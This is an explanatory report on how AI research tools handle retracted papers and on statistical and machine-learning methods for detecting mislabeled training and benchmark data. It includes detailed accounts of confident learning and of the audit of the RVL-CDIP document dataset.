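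False alarms were rare in that study, but not in one by Konradin Metze and colleagues, which Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes. Metze's team gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, 50 were papers by Boldt that still stand, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly marked almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other Boldts' papers. The author's reputation seems to have partly influenced their answers.

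Assistants that search for sources could in principle do better, since they can find retraction notices. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested three chatbots on 93 retracted papers about stem cells, using questions that restated a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, gave nine tools the keywords of 15 retracted papers and asked for an overview of the topic and relevant articles. The table shows how often some of these systems used a retracted paper without a warning.

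| Test | System | Retracted papers tested | Used without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review, June 2025 | Consensus | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| | Ai2 ScholarQA | 21 | 17 (81%) |
| | Perplexity | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| | Elicit | 21 | 5 (24%) |
| Yao and colleagues, early 2025 | Grok 3 | 93 | 37 (40%) |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 93 | 27 (29%) |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 1 (1%) |
| Labenbacher and colleagues, June–September 2025 | SciSpace | 15 | 8 (53%) |
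| | Consensus | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| | ChatGPT 5 | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| | Microsoft Copilot | 15 | 2 (13%) |

The three tests used different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable. Yao and colleagues' questions led directly to a retracted paper, which an ordinary user's question might never do. A low count of retracted papers can also be misleading. DeepSeek used only one because it rarely found the right paper, and it made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. ChatGPT-4o found far more of the retracted papers and warned about 47 of the 74 it used (46 according to the study's table).

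Labenbacher and colleagues also asked each tool to summarize each of the 15 retracted papers, say whether the journal had retracted it, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all three right for 8 papers. The three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all three right for any paper. The researchers suspect that these tools search rarely updated databases, but they did not test this. The scoring was strict, and a tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" if it did not mention the retraction.

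All three tests took place in 2025, and some companies have since changed their tools. After Consensus added retraction data from several sources, it cited 5 of MIT Technology Review's 21 papers instead of 18.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for tracking such progress:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all papers cited as support)

An answer that cites ten papers as support, including two retracted papers that it doesn't flag, scores 0.8. Retractions are rare in the literature as a whole, so a tool that never checks for them could still average about 0.998. The score is therefore informative only on topics with many retracted papers.

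### Where a correction gets lost

A retrieval system searches stored copies of documents rather than the original sources. Its operator collects the copies, extracts their text and cuts it into passages called chunks. The system stores the chunks in an index for fast searching and passes the ones that best match a question to the language model. A correction reaches the model only if every step preserves it.

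Errors can persist because the correction and the faulty document are often separate files. Many journals publish a retraction notice as a separate article linked to the paper, so a program that downloads only the paper misses the notice. Publishers also use labels such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern" in different ways, which makes automatic filtering harder. Retraction Watch keeps a central database of retractions, but people compile it by hand, and Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky avoids calling it comprehensive.

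Errors also persist in copies of papers. Researchers post copies on preprint servers and other websites, where the journal can't add a notice, and users upload their own files to AI systems. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes giving ChatGPT and Gemini a PDF of a retracted paper with no visible warning. Both summarized it as if it were sound. They did the same when "RETRACTED" was stamped across the page, and tended to detect the stamp only when asked directly about a retraction.

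Cutting a document into chunks can separate a warning from the text it applies to. If the word "retracted" appears only in the title, a chunk from the results section won't contain it unless the operator attaches the document's status to every chunk. Text extraction can also introduce new errors. A program that reads across two columns will produce the same kind of nonsense as the one that scanned the 1959 article.

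The index holds its own copy of the text, so a change at the source has no effect until the operator fetches the document again. How soon that should happen depends on how fast the sources change. In Tay's tests, a research tool called Undermind reported the retraction of a paper whose stored title included "RETRACTED" but missed the retraction of another whose stored title did not. This suggests that detecting a retraction can depend heavily on a single field in the index. Better data are available from the free catalog OpenAlex, which had 397 papers from Gracia's random sample of retracted papers and correctly marked 392 as retracted. Elicit uses OpenAlex to remove retracted papers, which may help explain its relatively low count in the table, though it still cited five.

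Even when a search tool's index correctly marks a paper as retracted, its answer may not mention the retraction. In a test of only two papers, Tay found that scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant summarized a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction, though both had it on record. Ai2 ScholarQA described one famous retraction well, apparently because other articles in its collection discussed it, but presented a little-known retracted paper as valid. The second case is probably more typical, since few retractions attract much comment.

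The model that writes the answer is unlikely to make up for a missing flag. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research, explains that a model has no principled way to discount a document its search returned. The resulting error can be hard to notice because the cited source exists. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that a single plausible but false document could mislead AI agents carrying out long searches, even when the other records contained the right answer. An operator who removes nine of ten copies of a false claim may therefore gain little.

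### Deleting a document and forgetting a claim

Deleting a paper and its chunks from the index stops the system from retrieving them, but other papers that cite it may repeat its claims. Of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample, 212 (53%) were cited a year or more after their retraction. Gracia could check only 24 of these citations in context. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

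The model may also repeat the claim from its training. In a second experiment, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers, excluding papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. They asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true, without giving it any documents. It answered yes, or leaned that way, about two-thirds of the time. Some of the claims may be true on other evidence, but at least one had been known to be false for over a decade. So if an operator deletes a retracted paper and leaves nothing in its place, a model may still repeat the claim, with no source for readers to check.

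Keeping the document with a clear label may work better. Gracia showed the five models the wrong and corrected versions of each legal passage side by side and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time. When each passage had a date and a note saying whether it was the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, in 65%. This was an easy test because the label nearly stated the answer. In real use, the label would first have to stay with the passage through the steps described above. Tay recommends that research tools leave out retracted papers by default and, when a user has reason to see one, give the model the retraction notice along with it.

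Labenbacher and colleagues suggest also checking the finished answer by comparing its references with the retraction records of Crossref or PubMed. This would catch a retracted paper whether the reference came from a search or from the model's training, which matters because removing a claim from a trained model is far harder. It would not catch a claim that the model repeats without a citation.

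## How do machine-learning methods find and count wrong labels?

A program can look for wrong labels without a list of the right answers. Most methods train a model on the data, errors included, and flag the records where its predictions conflict with the labels. The model usually learns the right patterns despite the errors, but it may flag a correct label because the record is unusual, or miss a wrong one because it has learned the same mistake.

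### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates how many labels are wrong and identifies which ones probably are. It needs only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, *Confident Learning*, 2019).

The probabilities have to come from a model that was not trained on the record's label, because a large model can memorize a wrong label and then assign it a high probability. The usual solution is cross-validation. The auditor splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three, and uses it to predict the labels of the fourth. After four rounds, each with a different part held out, every record has an out-of-sample prediction, meaning one from a model that was not trained on that record.

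Take ten of the firm's scanned pages, six labeled "letter" and four labeled "invoice". (Ten pages are too few to train a real model, but they are enough to show the arithmetic.)

| Page | Given label | Probability of letter | Probability of invoice | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | letter |
| B | letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | letter |
| C | letter | 0.85 | 0.15 | letter |
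| D | letter | 0.80 | 0.20 | letter |
| E | letter | 0.60 | 0.40 | not counted |
| F | letter | 0.10 | 0.90 | invoice |
| G | invoice | 0.20 | 0.80 | invoice |
| H | invoice | 0.30 | 0.70 | invoice |
| I | invoice | 0.45 | 0.55 | not counted |
| J | invoice | 0.65 | 0.35 | not counted |

The last column depends on a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that class among the records that carry its label. For letters, the threshold is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.10) ÷ 6 = 0.70. For invoices, it is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.35) ÷ 4 = 0.60. A page counts as a likely letter if its letter probability is at least 0.70, and as a likely invoice if its invoice probability is at least 0.60. A record that reaches more than one threshold is assigned to the most probable of those classes, and one that reaches none is left out.

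Confident learning does not count page J as a letter, because 0.65 is below the threshold for letters in this dataset. A simpler rule that flags every page for which the model prefers another class would flag J. Setting a separate threshold for each class also helps when a model is overconfident about one class, since that class then has a higher threshold.

The next step is to count the pages by given label and likely true label.

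| Given label | Likely letter | Likely invoice | Pages counted | Pages with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| invoice | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Three pages are missing from the counts, so the method scales each row up to the number of pages with that label and then divides by the size of the dataset:

estimated share = (count in the cell ÷ pages counted in the row) × pages with this label ÷ all pages

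For letters that are likely invoices, this gives (1 ÷ 5) × 6 ÷ 10 = 0.12. The four results form a joint distribution, which gives the share of the dataset with each combination of given and true label.

| Given label | Truly a letter | Truly an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| invoice | 0 | 0.40 |

The estimated error rate is the sum of the cells where the two labels differ, here 12%, or 1.2 pages. The auditor can rank the pages by margin to decide which to flag. A page's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Page F has the lowest margin, −0.80, followed by J at −0.30. Since 1.2 rounds to one page, the auditor flags F. A person still has to check it, because F could be a real letter that contains a table of prices.

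The scaling step assumes that the uncounted pages are mislabeled as often as the counted pages with the same label. If J turned out to be a letter and F an invoice, the true error rate would be 20%.

Confident learning also assumes that every record has one true label, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The firm's clerks broke the second assumption because they mislabeled only invoices on headed paper. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) note in *AQuA*, a comparison of error-finding methods, that most early research made the same assumption, and that interest is growing in errors that depend on the individual record.

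Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions. Each label must be more likely on records that belong to its class than on records from any other class. The model's probabilities can be inaccurate, but not by enough to put any probability on the wrong side of its threshold. Requiring this comes close to assuming the model is already right about the doubtful records, so the proof gives little assurance about a real dataset.

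Confident learning finds many errors but also flags many correct labels. Northcutt and colleagues planted wrong labels in 20% or 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Several versions of the method found 78–96% of the planted errors, and 64–82% of the labels they flagged were wrong. The researchers then checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet's training set, where nobody had planted errors. Only 58% had any fault, even counting pictures with two valid labels and pictures from overlapping classes. In a set of Amazon reviews, a simple text model mistook sarcasm for praise and flagged one-star reviews such as "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b."

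The table of counts can also reveal problems with the classes themselves. For ImageNet's training set, the table listed 645 images labeled "projectile" that were likely "missile", and 433 labeled "missile" that were likely "projectile". Such large numbers in both directions suggest that the two classes overlap.

### Signals from the training process

Other methods track a model's loss on each record during training. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the given label. A common version is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to that label, so the loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 2.3 when p is 0.10. Training usually takes many passes through the data. According to *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026), the loss tends to fall steadily for correctly labeled images but stays high or fluctuates for mislabeled ones. An auditor can rank records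 by loss, or have a program divide them into two groups by how their losses change during training. The timing matters because a large model eventually memorizes the wrong labels too, and their loss then falls.

The area under the margin, or AUM, uses more of the training history. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, give the example of a picture of a bird labeled "dog". The other bird pictures push the model toward "bird", and only this one pushes it toward "dog". After each pass through the training data, the method takes the model's raw score for the given label and subtracts the highest score for any other class. The AUM is the average of these differences. If they are −3, −2 and −1 over three passes, the AUM is −2, a sign that the label may be wrong.

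A cutoff of zero can flag many correct labels, however. When Pleiss and colleagues planted errors in 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images also had a negative AUM. To find a better cutoff, they moved some training images into an invented class. The model can learn these labels only by memorizing them, as it would with real errors. The method flags any other image whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of AUMs in the invented class. A second run puts different images in the invented class so that the first set can be checked too.

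With many planted errors, precision and recall were at least 90%. All the methods that Pleiss and colleagues tested did worst when there were fewer errors and more classes, conditions closer to those in most published datasets.

All these methods can flag rare or difficult records as errors. A dog of an uncommon breed may have a high loss because the model has seen few others like it. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two pictures of harmless moles, one mislabeled as melanoma and the other correctly labeled but hard to recognize. The model's uncertainty did not reliably distinguish them. Comparing its predictions with the labels helped, because the predictions for mislabeled images mostly conflicted with the label throughout training, while those for difficult images sometimes matched it. AUM uses this difference, but a record that the model never learns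 to recognize will still look mislabeled. An auditor who deletes the lowest-ranked records without checking them may therefore remove the only examples of an unusual case.

### The audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known image, text and sound datasets. For each dataset, they estimated the number of wrong labels and flagged that many records, starting with those with the lowest margins.

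Five crowd workers then compared each flagged record with examples of its labeled class and of the class the model predicted. They said whether the record belonged to the first class, the second, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many flagged records to check them all, so the workers checked a random sample.

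| Dataset | Records | Flagged | Checked flags confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (drawings) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
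| 20news (forum posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The unweighted average of the ten error rates was 3.3%, so MNIST's 10,000 digits count as much as QuickDraw's 50 million drawings. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. Without that check, the error count would have been about twice as high for ImageNet and more than six times as high for MNIST.

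Northcutt and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because the workers never saw the unflagged records. To estimate how many errors had been missed, experts examined one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet class, spending about 67 seconds on each label instead of the crowd workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because about 89% of the images were unflagged, the estimated error rate for ImageNet rose from 6% to nearly 20%. Confident learning had therefore caught less than a third of the errors. More than half of the faulty unflagged images showed both classes, so the increase would be smaller under a stricter definition of an error.

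The number of confirmed errors also depends on the definition of an error. IMDB labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 725 of its labels were confirmed as errors. A majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of these, and the workers reached no majority on the other 552. An auditor who counted only labels with a clear replacement could report an error rate well below the supposed lower bound.

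Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it changed the ranking greatly on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a new label. On those images, NASNet-large fell from first under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Larger models may have learned more of the labelers' habits, or their developers may have tuned them to the old labels.

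How the researchers chose these images may explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 model flagged the images and also proposed the new labels, which favors models that tend to give the same answers as ResNet-50. One version of ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second.

Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labeled images at random to see how many errors it would take to change which model ranked higher. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels when the share of images with a clear replacement label rose from 2.9% to about 9%. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence because that dataset had only 18 such images.

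### Missing labels in earthquake recordings and street scenes

Confident learning checks the labels a record has, but sometimes the main problem is a missing label. In a recording of ground motion, for example, labels mark when the waves from an earthquake arrive. If two earthquakes occur close together, the labels may mark only one.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets*, Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025) used two existing neural networks, PhaseNet and EQTransformer, to check 8.6 million examples from eight datasets. They flagged a recording when both networks found an earthquake that had no label. Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, but it also misses errors. Some recordings contained extra earthquakes that only PhaseNet found, so the researchers did not count them.

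The share of recordings with unlabeled earthquakes ranged from 0.01% in the STEAD dataset to 7.98% in the Italian dataset INSTANCE. The simple average across datasets was 3.9%. Pooling the recordings gives a higher share, about 5.5%, because CEED, the largest dataset at 4.1 million recordings, had an error rate of 6.1%.

The researchers also used the same two networks to check recordings labeled as noise, which should contain no earthquakes. The networks were far more reliable on some datasets than on others. In STEAD, they flagged 208 noise recordings, and inspection confirmed 194. In the Texas dataset TXED, they flagged 458, but only 16 clearly contained an earthquake. For the much larger number of recordings with a missing label, Aguilar Suarez and Beroza inspected random samples and adjusted their rules to reduce false alarms, but did not publish what share of the flagged recordings were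 real errors. They consider 3.9% a lower bound, which is true only if the networks raised fewer false alarms than the number of errors they missed.

The networks also learned from data with the same kind of errors, including some of the data they were checking. STEAD's very low rate may be due to careful quality control and short recordings, as the researchers suggest, but a network trained on STEAD will also tend to agree with its labels.

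Missing labels are also common in photographs where every object should have a box drawn around it. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used datasets. In 5,000 images from one of them, COCO, they found 16,219 missing boxes and only 254 objects with the wrong class. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the missing boxes amounted to 57.4% of the original number of boxes. The figure fell to 2.4% when they counted only larger objects that annotators identified with high confidence, so most of the missing boxes were for small or doubtful objects that the original annotators may have had reason to skip.

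Automatic methods find only some of these omissions. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project on KITTI's pedestrians, found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the label errors. For *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) deleted some labels, changed the class of others and added labels for objects that did not exist, then trained a model specifically to find these errors. They identified 459 real errors in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes.

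### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review a record without training on the dataset, and it can give a reason that a person can check. It can also help find missing labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) examines labels for what a text reveals about its speaker, such as sex or diet. Among the records where a model and the original annotators disagreed, the labels the annotators had given were usually right, but for most attributes the annotators had missed many cases, often about half. The model found, for example, that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker.

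Language models can be very good at catching errors and still raise many false alarms. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared the judgments of a panel of models with an author's on 500 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. The panel caught 97.4% of the faulty translations, but 64.5% of the translations it flagged were faulty. That works out to about 102 of the 310 good translations wrongly flagged, mostly for supposed minor errors.

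The precision would be much lower on cleaner data. The sample contained an unusually large share of errors, 190 out of 500. If only 5% of the translations were faulty and the panel behaved the same way, it would catch about 49 errors in every 1,000 translations and wrongly flag about 313 good ones, for a precision of about 13%.

Some models raise fewer false alarms. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with human verdicts on 1,853 answers to factual questions. The model missed 0.46% of the wrong answers and rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The researchers had first removed 147 answers that the model marked wrong at first but right on a second check, which probably improved the result.

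Whether a flag counts as correct can depend on how the auditor treats ambiguous records. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked at tests in which a model decides whether a text supports a claim. The researchers selected examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label and three language-model judges all approved that model's reasoning. People then checked 344 of these examples. They found that the original label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. The flags' precision was 34% if only wrong labels count as faults, or 80% if ambiguous examples count too.

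A reviewer that also proposes corrections can save more work, but some of those corrections then go into the dataset unchecked. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. Two people trained in logic found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO records (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS records. Google's language model Gemma marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong.

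Brunello and colleagues then had language models review the formulas and rewrite those they rejected, while people checked the most suspicious records. FOLIO's accuracy reached 90% after people had reviewed about 20% of the records. Without guidance, they would have had to review more than 76% to reach the same accuracy. But FOLIO was 57.5% correct at the start, so human corrections to 20% of the records could have raised it to 77.5% at most, and the rest of the improvement must have come from the models' rewrites. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of finding errors and rewriting formulas, and does not show how many errors the models would find if they only reviewed.

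### Checking the data used to train language models

Developers often train language models on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with a label for the one that somebody preferred. HH-RLHF is a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and estimates of its error rate vary. The algorithm in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39.0% of the dataset's records. *RLTHF* (2025) instead trained a model on all the labels to predict people's preferences, and the model's predictions differed from 25% of those labels.

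Neither figure is a confirmed error rate. *RLTHF* reversed the labels that differed from its model's predictions, then trained a chatbot on the result. That chatbot beat the starting model in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, but not that all 25% were wrong. In another preference dataset, SHP, the *Optimal Transport* algorithm flagged 47.8% of the records. With two answers to choose from, random labels would be wrong half the time, so a figure this high may mean that the algorithm cannot predict these preferences.

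Some preference records may not have a true label at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that when annotators in the PRISM dataset scored pairs of answers to similar prompts, the typical annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs. Confident learning and similar methods cannot tell this inconsistency from a mistake.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions between similar records. Their method gives a language model one record as an example and measures whether it makes the answer in a similar record more or less probable. They applied it to 8,433 top-rated answers in HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, and flagged 344 that made similar records' answers less probable. They then searched for similar answers with low ratings, which gave 70 pairs. A second language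 model judged that 18 of these (26%) were real contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 randomly chosen pairs (6%). The method also includes a score that protects rare prompts from deletion.

Mathematics data seem easier to check, since a problem usually has a definite answer. During training, a program rewards the model when its answer matches the key, so a wrong key leads the program to reward a wrong answer. To remove wrong keys, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) had the model DeepSeek-R1 try each problem up to eight times and kept only problems where its most frequent answer matched the key. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) used a looser rule, accepting a key if any of up to five attempts matched it. The first attempt confirmed about 80% of the keys, and four more attempts at each remaining problem confirmed another 8%.

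Both rules can remove correct problems that are too hard for the model, which are often the most useful for training. The people who inspected the problems DeepSeek-R1 never solved often found ambiguous wording or scanning errors, but *AceReason-Nemotron* gives no figure. The looser rule keeps more hard problems, but it also gives a wrong answer key more chances to match a wrong answer from the model.

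A mismatch can also come from an error in the program that compares the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an audit of 226,000 answers that such programs had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of the correct answers differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found the same problem in a dataset of supposedly incorrect answers, where 8 of 20 chosen at random were correct.

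Mathematics collections also contain many problems copied from one another. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) counted 1.67 million problems in sixteen public collections, of which only 1.20 million were distinct. A developer who finds a wrong answer key may therefore have to correct it in several collections.

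## Can an algorithm's count of errors be trusted?

An algorithm's count of errors is hard to check, because somebody has to read the records it passed as well as the ones it flagged. People have reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in one large dataset, and *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* compares their review with confident learning, which looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. On the 40,000 pages in the comparison, the reviewers rejected or doubted 11.8% of the labels, while confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model.

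### A benchmark made from lawsuit files

RVL-CDIP is the standard test for programs that sort scanned documents by type. Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis (2015) released it in *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval*, with 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and resume, and about 25,000 pages in each. The pages come from an archive of about seven million documents made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Staff at the library that hosted the documents probably tagged them by type later, though there is no record of who did. Harley and colleagues knew that the archive had "missing or erroneous tags" and that their categories overlapped. They chose the categories partly because each had enough pages, and they published no definitions.

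RVL-CDIP became popular anyway, and 23 of the 34 papers surveyed in the audit tested document classification on it alone. A model can reach the best reported accuracy, 98.8%, only by matching most of the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

### Two years of reading

The researchers needed to define the categories before they could call a label wrong. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and described what they found. When the same kind of page appeared in two categories, they often assigned it to the one where it was more common. Checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages they read and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so under their criteria a check belongs in "budget". They revised these criteria during the review whenever they found a page they could not classify.

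Seven undergraduate volunteers then inspected every page in the dataset over about two years. They worked through batches of 1,000 pages from a single category and marked "yes", "no" or "unsure" for whether each page met that category's criteria. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the review is more likely to have missed errors than to have flagged correct pages as errors. On a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, the annotators' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

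The review found a fault in 10.5% of the labels. About half of these pages (5.17% of the dataset) were "unknown", meaning they fit none of the 16 categories. Another 3.84% were "wrong", meaning they belonged in a different category, and 1.49% were "mixed", meaning they fit more than one. The reviewers could not decide on a further 0.98%. The error rate could be from 3.84% to 11.48%, depending on which of these groups count as errors.

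The error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Many of the pages wrongly labeled "letter" were memos. The reviewers moved 3,253 pages from "letter" to "memo" and only 92 the other way. Other categories were often mistaken for each other. For example, the reviewers moved 1,846 pages from "invoice" to "budget" and 1,499 from "budget" to "invoice".

### What confident learning found

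To test confident learning, the researchers trained eleven models on the 320,000 training pages with their original labels. Each model predicted the categories of the 40,000 test pages, which it had not seen, and standard software compared those predictions with the labels. Human reviewers had found 4,317 faulty labels among these pages and were unsure about 402 more. The comparison counts all 4,719 as wrong.

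LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's words, layout and image, led the software to flag 2.2% of the pages, or about 880. Of these, 57.1% had a wrong label according to the review. The rounded percentages give these counts:

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 502 | 378 | 880 |
| Not flagged | 4,217 | 34,903 | 39,120 |
| Total | 4,719 | 35,281 | 40,000 |

The flags caught 502 of the 4,719 wrong labels, or about 11%. Correcting all 502 would lower the error rate only from 11.8% to 10.5%. The software estimated that 2.0% of the labels were wrong, or about 800 pages, which is less than a fifth of the number the reviewers found.

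The other models did somewhat better. VGG-16, an older image model, gave the highest estimate, 6.0%, and the highest recall, 22.8%. A cruder rule, which flags every page where the model's prediction differs from the label, caught 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels.

Confident learning assumes that every page has one true label, but many of these pages have none or several, so it may be fairer to compare the software's estimates with only the pages that had a clear replacement label. There were 1,166 of these, or 2.9% of the test pages, which is well within the range of the estimates. The match is a coincidence, though, because the software flagged only 11.1% to 26.1% of those pages.

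A formula from Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, shows how such coincidences arise:

share of records flagged = error rate × recall ÷ precision

For LayoutLMv3, this is 11.8% × 10.5 ÷ 57.1, or 2.2%. When recall and precision are equal, even if both are low, the share flagged equals the true error rate because there are as many false alarms as missed errors. The audit's results for individual categories, averaged over the eleven models, include two cases of this.

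| Category | Labels wrong, by human review | Pages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 68.5% | 12.3% |
| Form | 16.5% | 10.6% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| Specification | 3.4% | 3.5% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 1.6% | 39.1% | 32.0% |

For specifications and resumes, the share of labels flagged almost exactly matched the share that were wrong, but the flags missed about two-thirds of the errors, and most of the flagged labels were correct. The flags are also a poor guide to where reviewers should look first. A larger share of presentations than of letters was flagged, although letters had nearly five times the error rate.

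Confident learning can therefore do well in tests that score only the total number of errors. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) planted errors in the labels of satellite images and compared three methods of finding them. Confident learning gave the best estimates of the overall error rate, off by an average of 6.4% of the true rate on one dataset. Its precision and recall were only modest, but they were more evenly balanced than those of the other two methods.

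### Why the most accurate model found the fewest errors

Of the eleven models, LayoutLMv3 had the highest accuracy on the original labels, 94.8%, but caught the fewest errors because it had learned the labelers' mistakes. On the 1,166 pages with a clear replacement label, it predicted the old label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word counts predicted the old label for 56.8% and the corrected one for 34.6%. Confident learning does not flag a wrong label when the model predicts that same label.

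But accuracy alone does not predict how many errors a model will reveal. SqueezeNet, the least accurate of the eleven models at 88.7%, caught 16.4% of the wrong labels, while BERT, a text model with 92.3% accuracy, caught 22.5%.

The models learned some of the wrong labels from marks unrelated to a document's type. About 92% of the pages have an identification code from the litigation, which indicates where the page was in the archive and therefore how somebody probably tagged it. A classifier that used only these codes was right 69% of the time. When the researchers erased the codes from the test pages, the image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points of accuracy on the unknown, mixed and unsure pages, but only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. The models had used the codes mainly to reproduce labels that the page's content did not support.

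One recurring page is a placeholder with the words "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and 375 of the 494 pages with similar wording are labeled "advertisement". The researchers trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements. Comparing the labels with these predictions could expose the 11 placeholders that have some other label, but would miss the 43 wrongly labeled "advertisement".

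### The earlier sample and the full review

Three years before the full audit, *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Lim and Leach, 2023) estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, based on a check of 16,000 training pages, 1,000 from each category. The full audit reviewed all 320,000 training pages and found 8.97%. Both figures exclude mixed pages. The sample's margin of error was about 0.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 0.9-point gap.

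The audit suggests two reasons for the gap. Annotators who review a whole category see more borderline pages, and some patterns become visible only across many pages. For example, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation", and the annotators noticed only after seeing many of them that "presentation" had more. The audit also acknowledges that the same group produced both figures and may have become better at recognizing errors.

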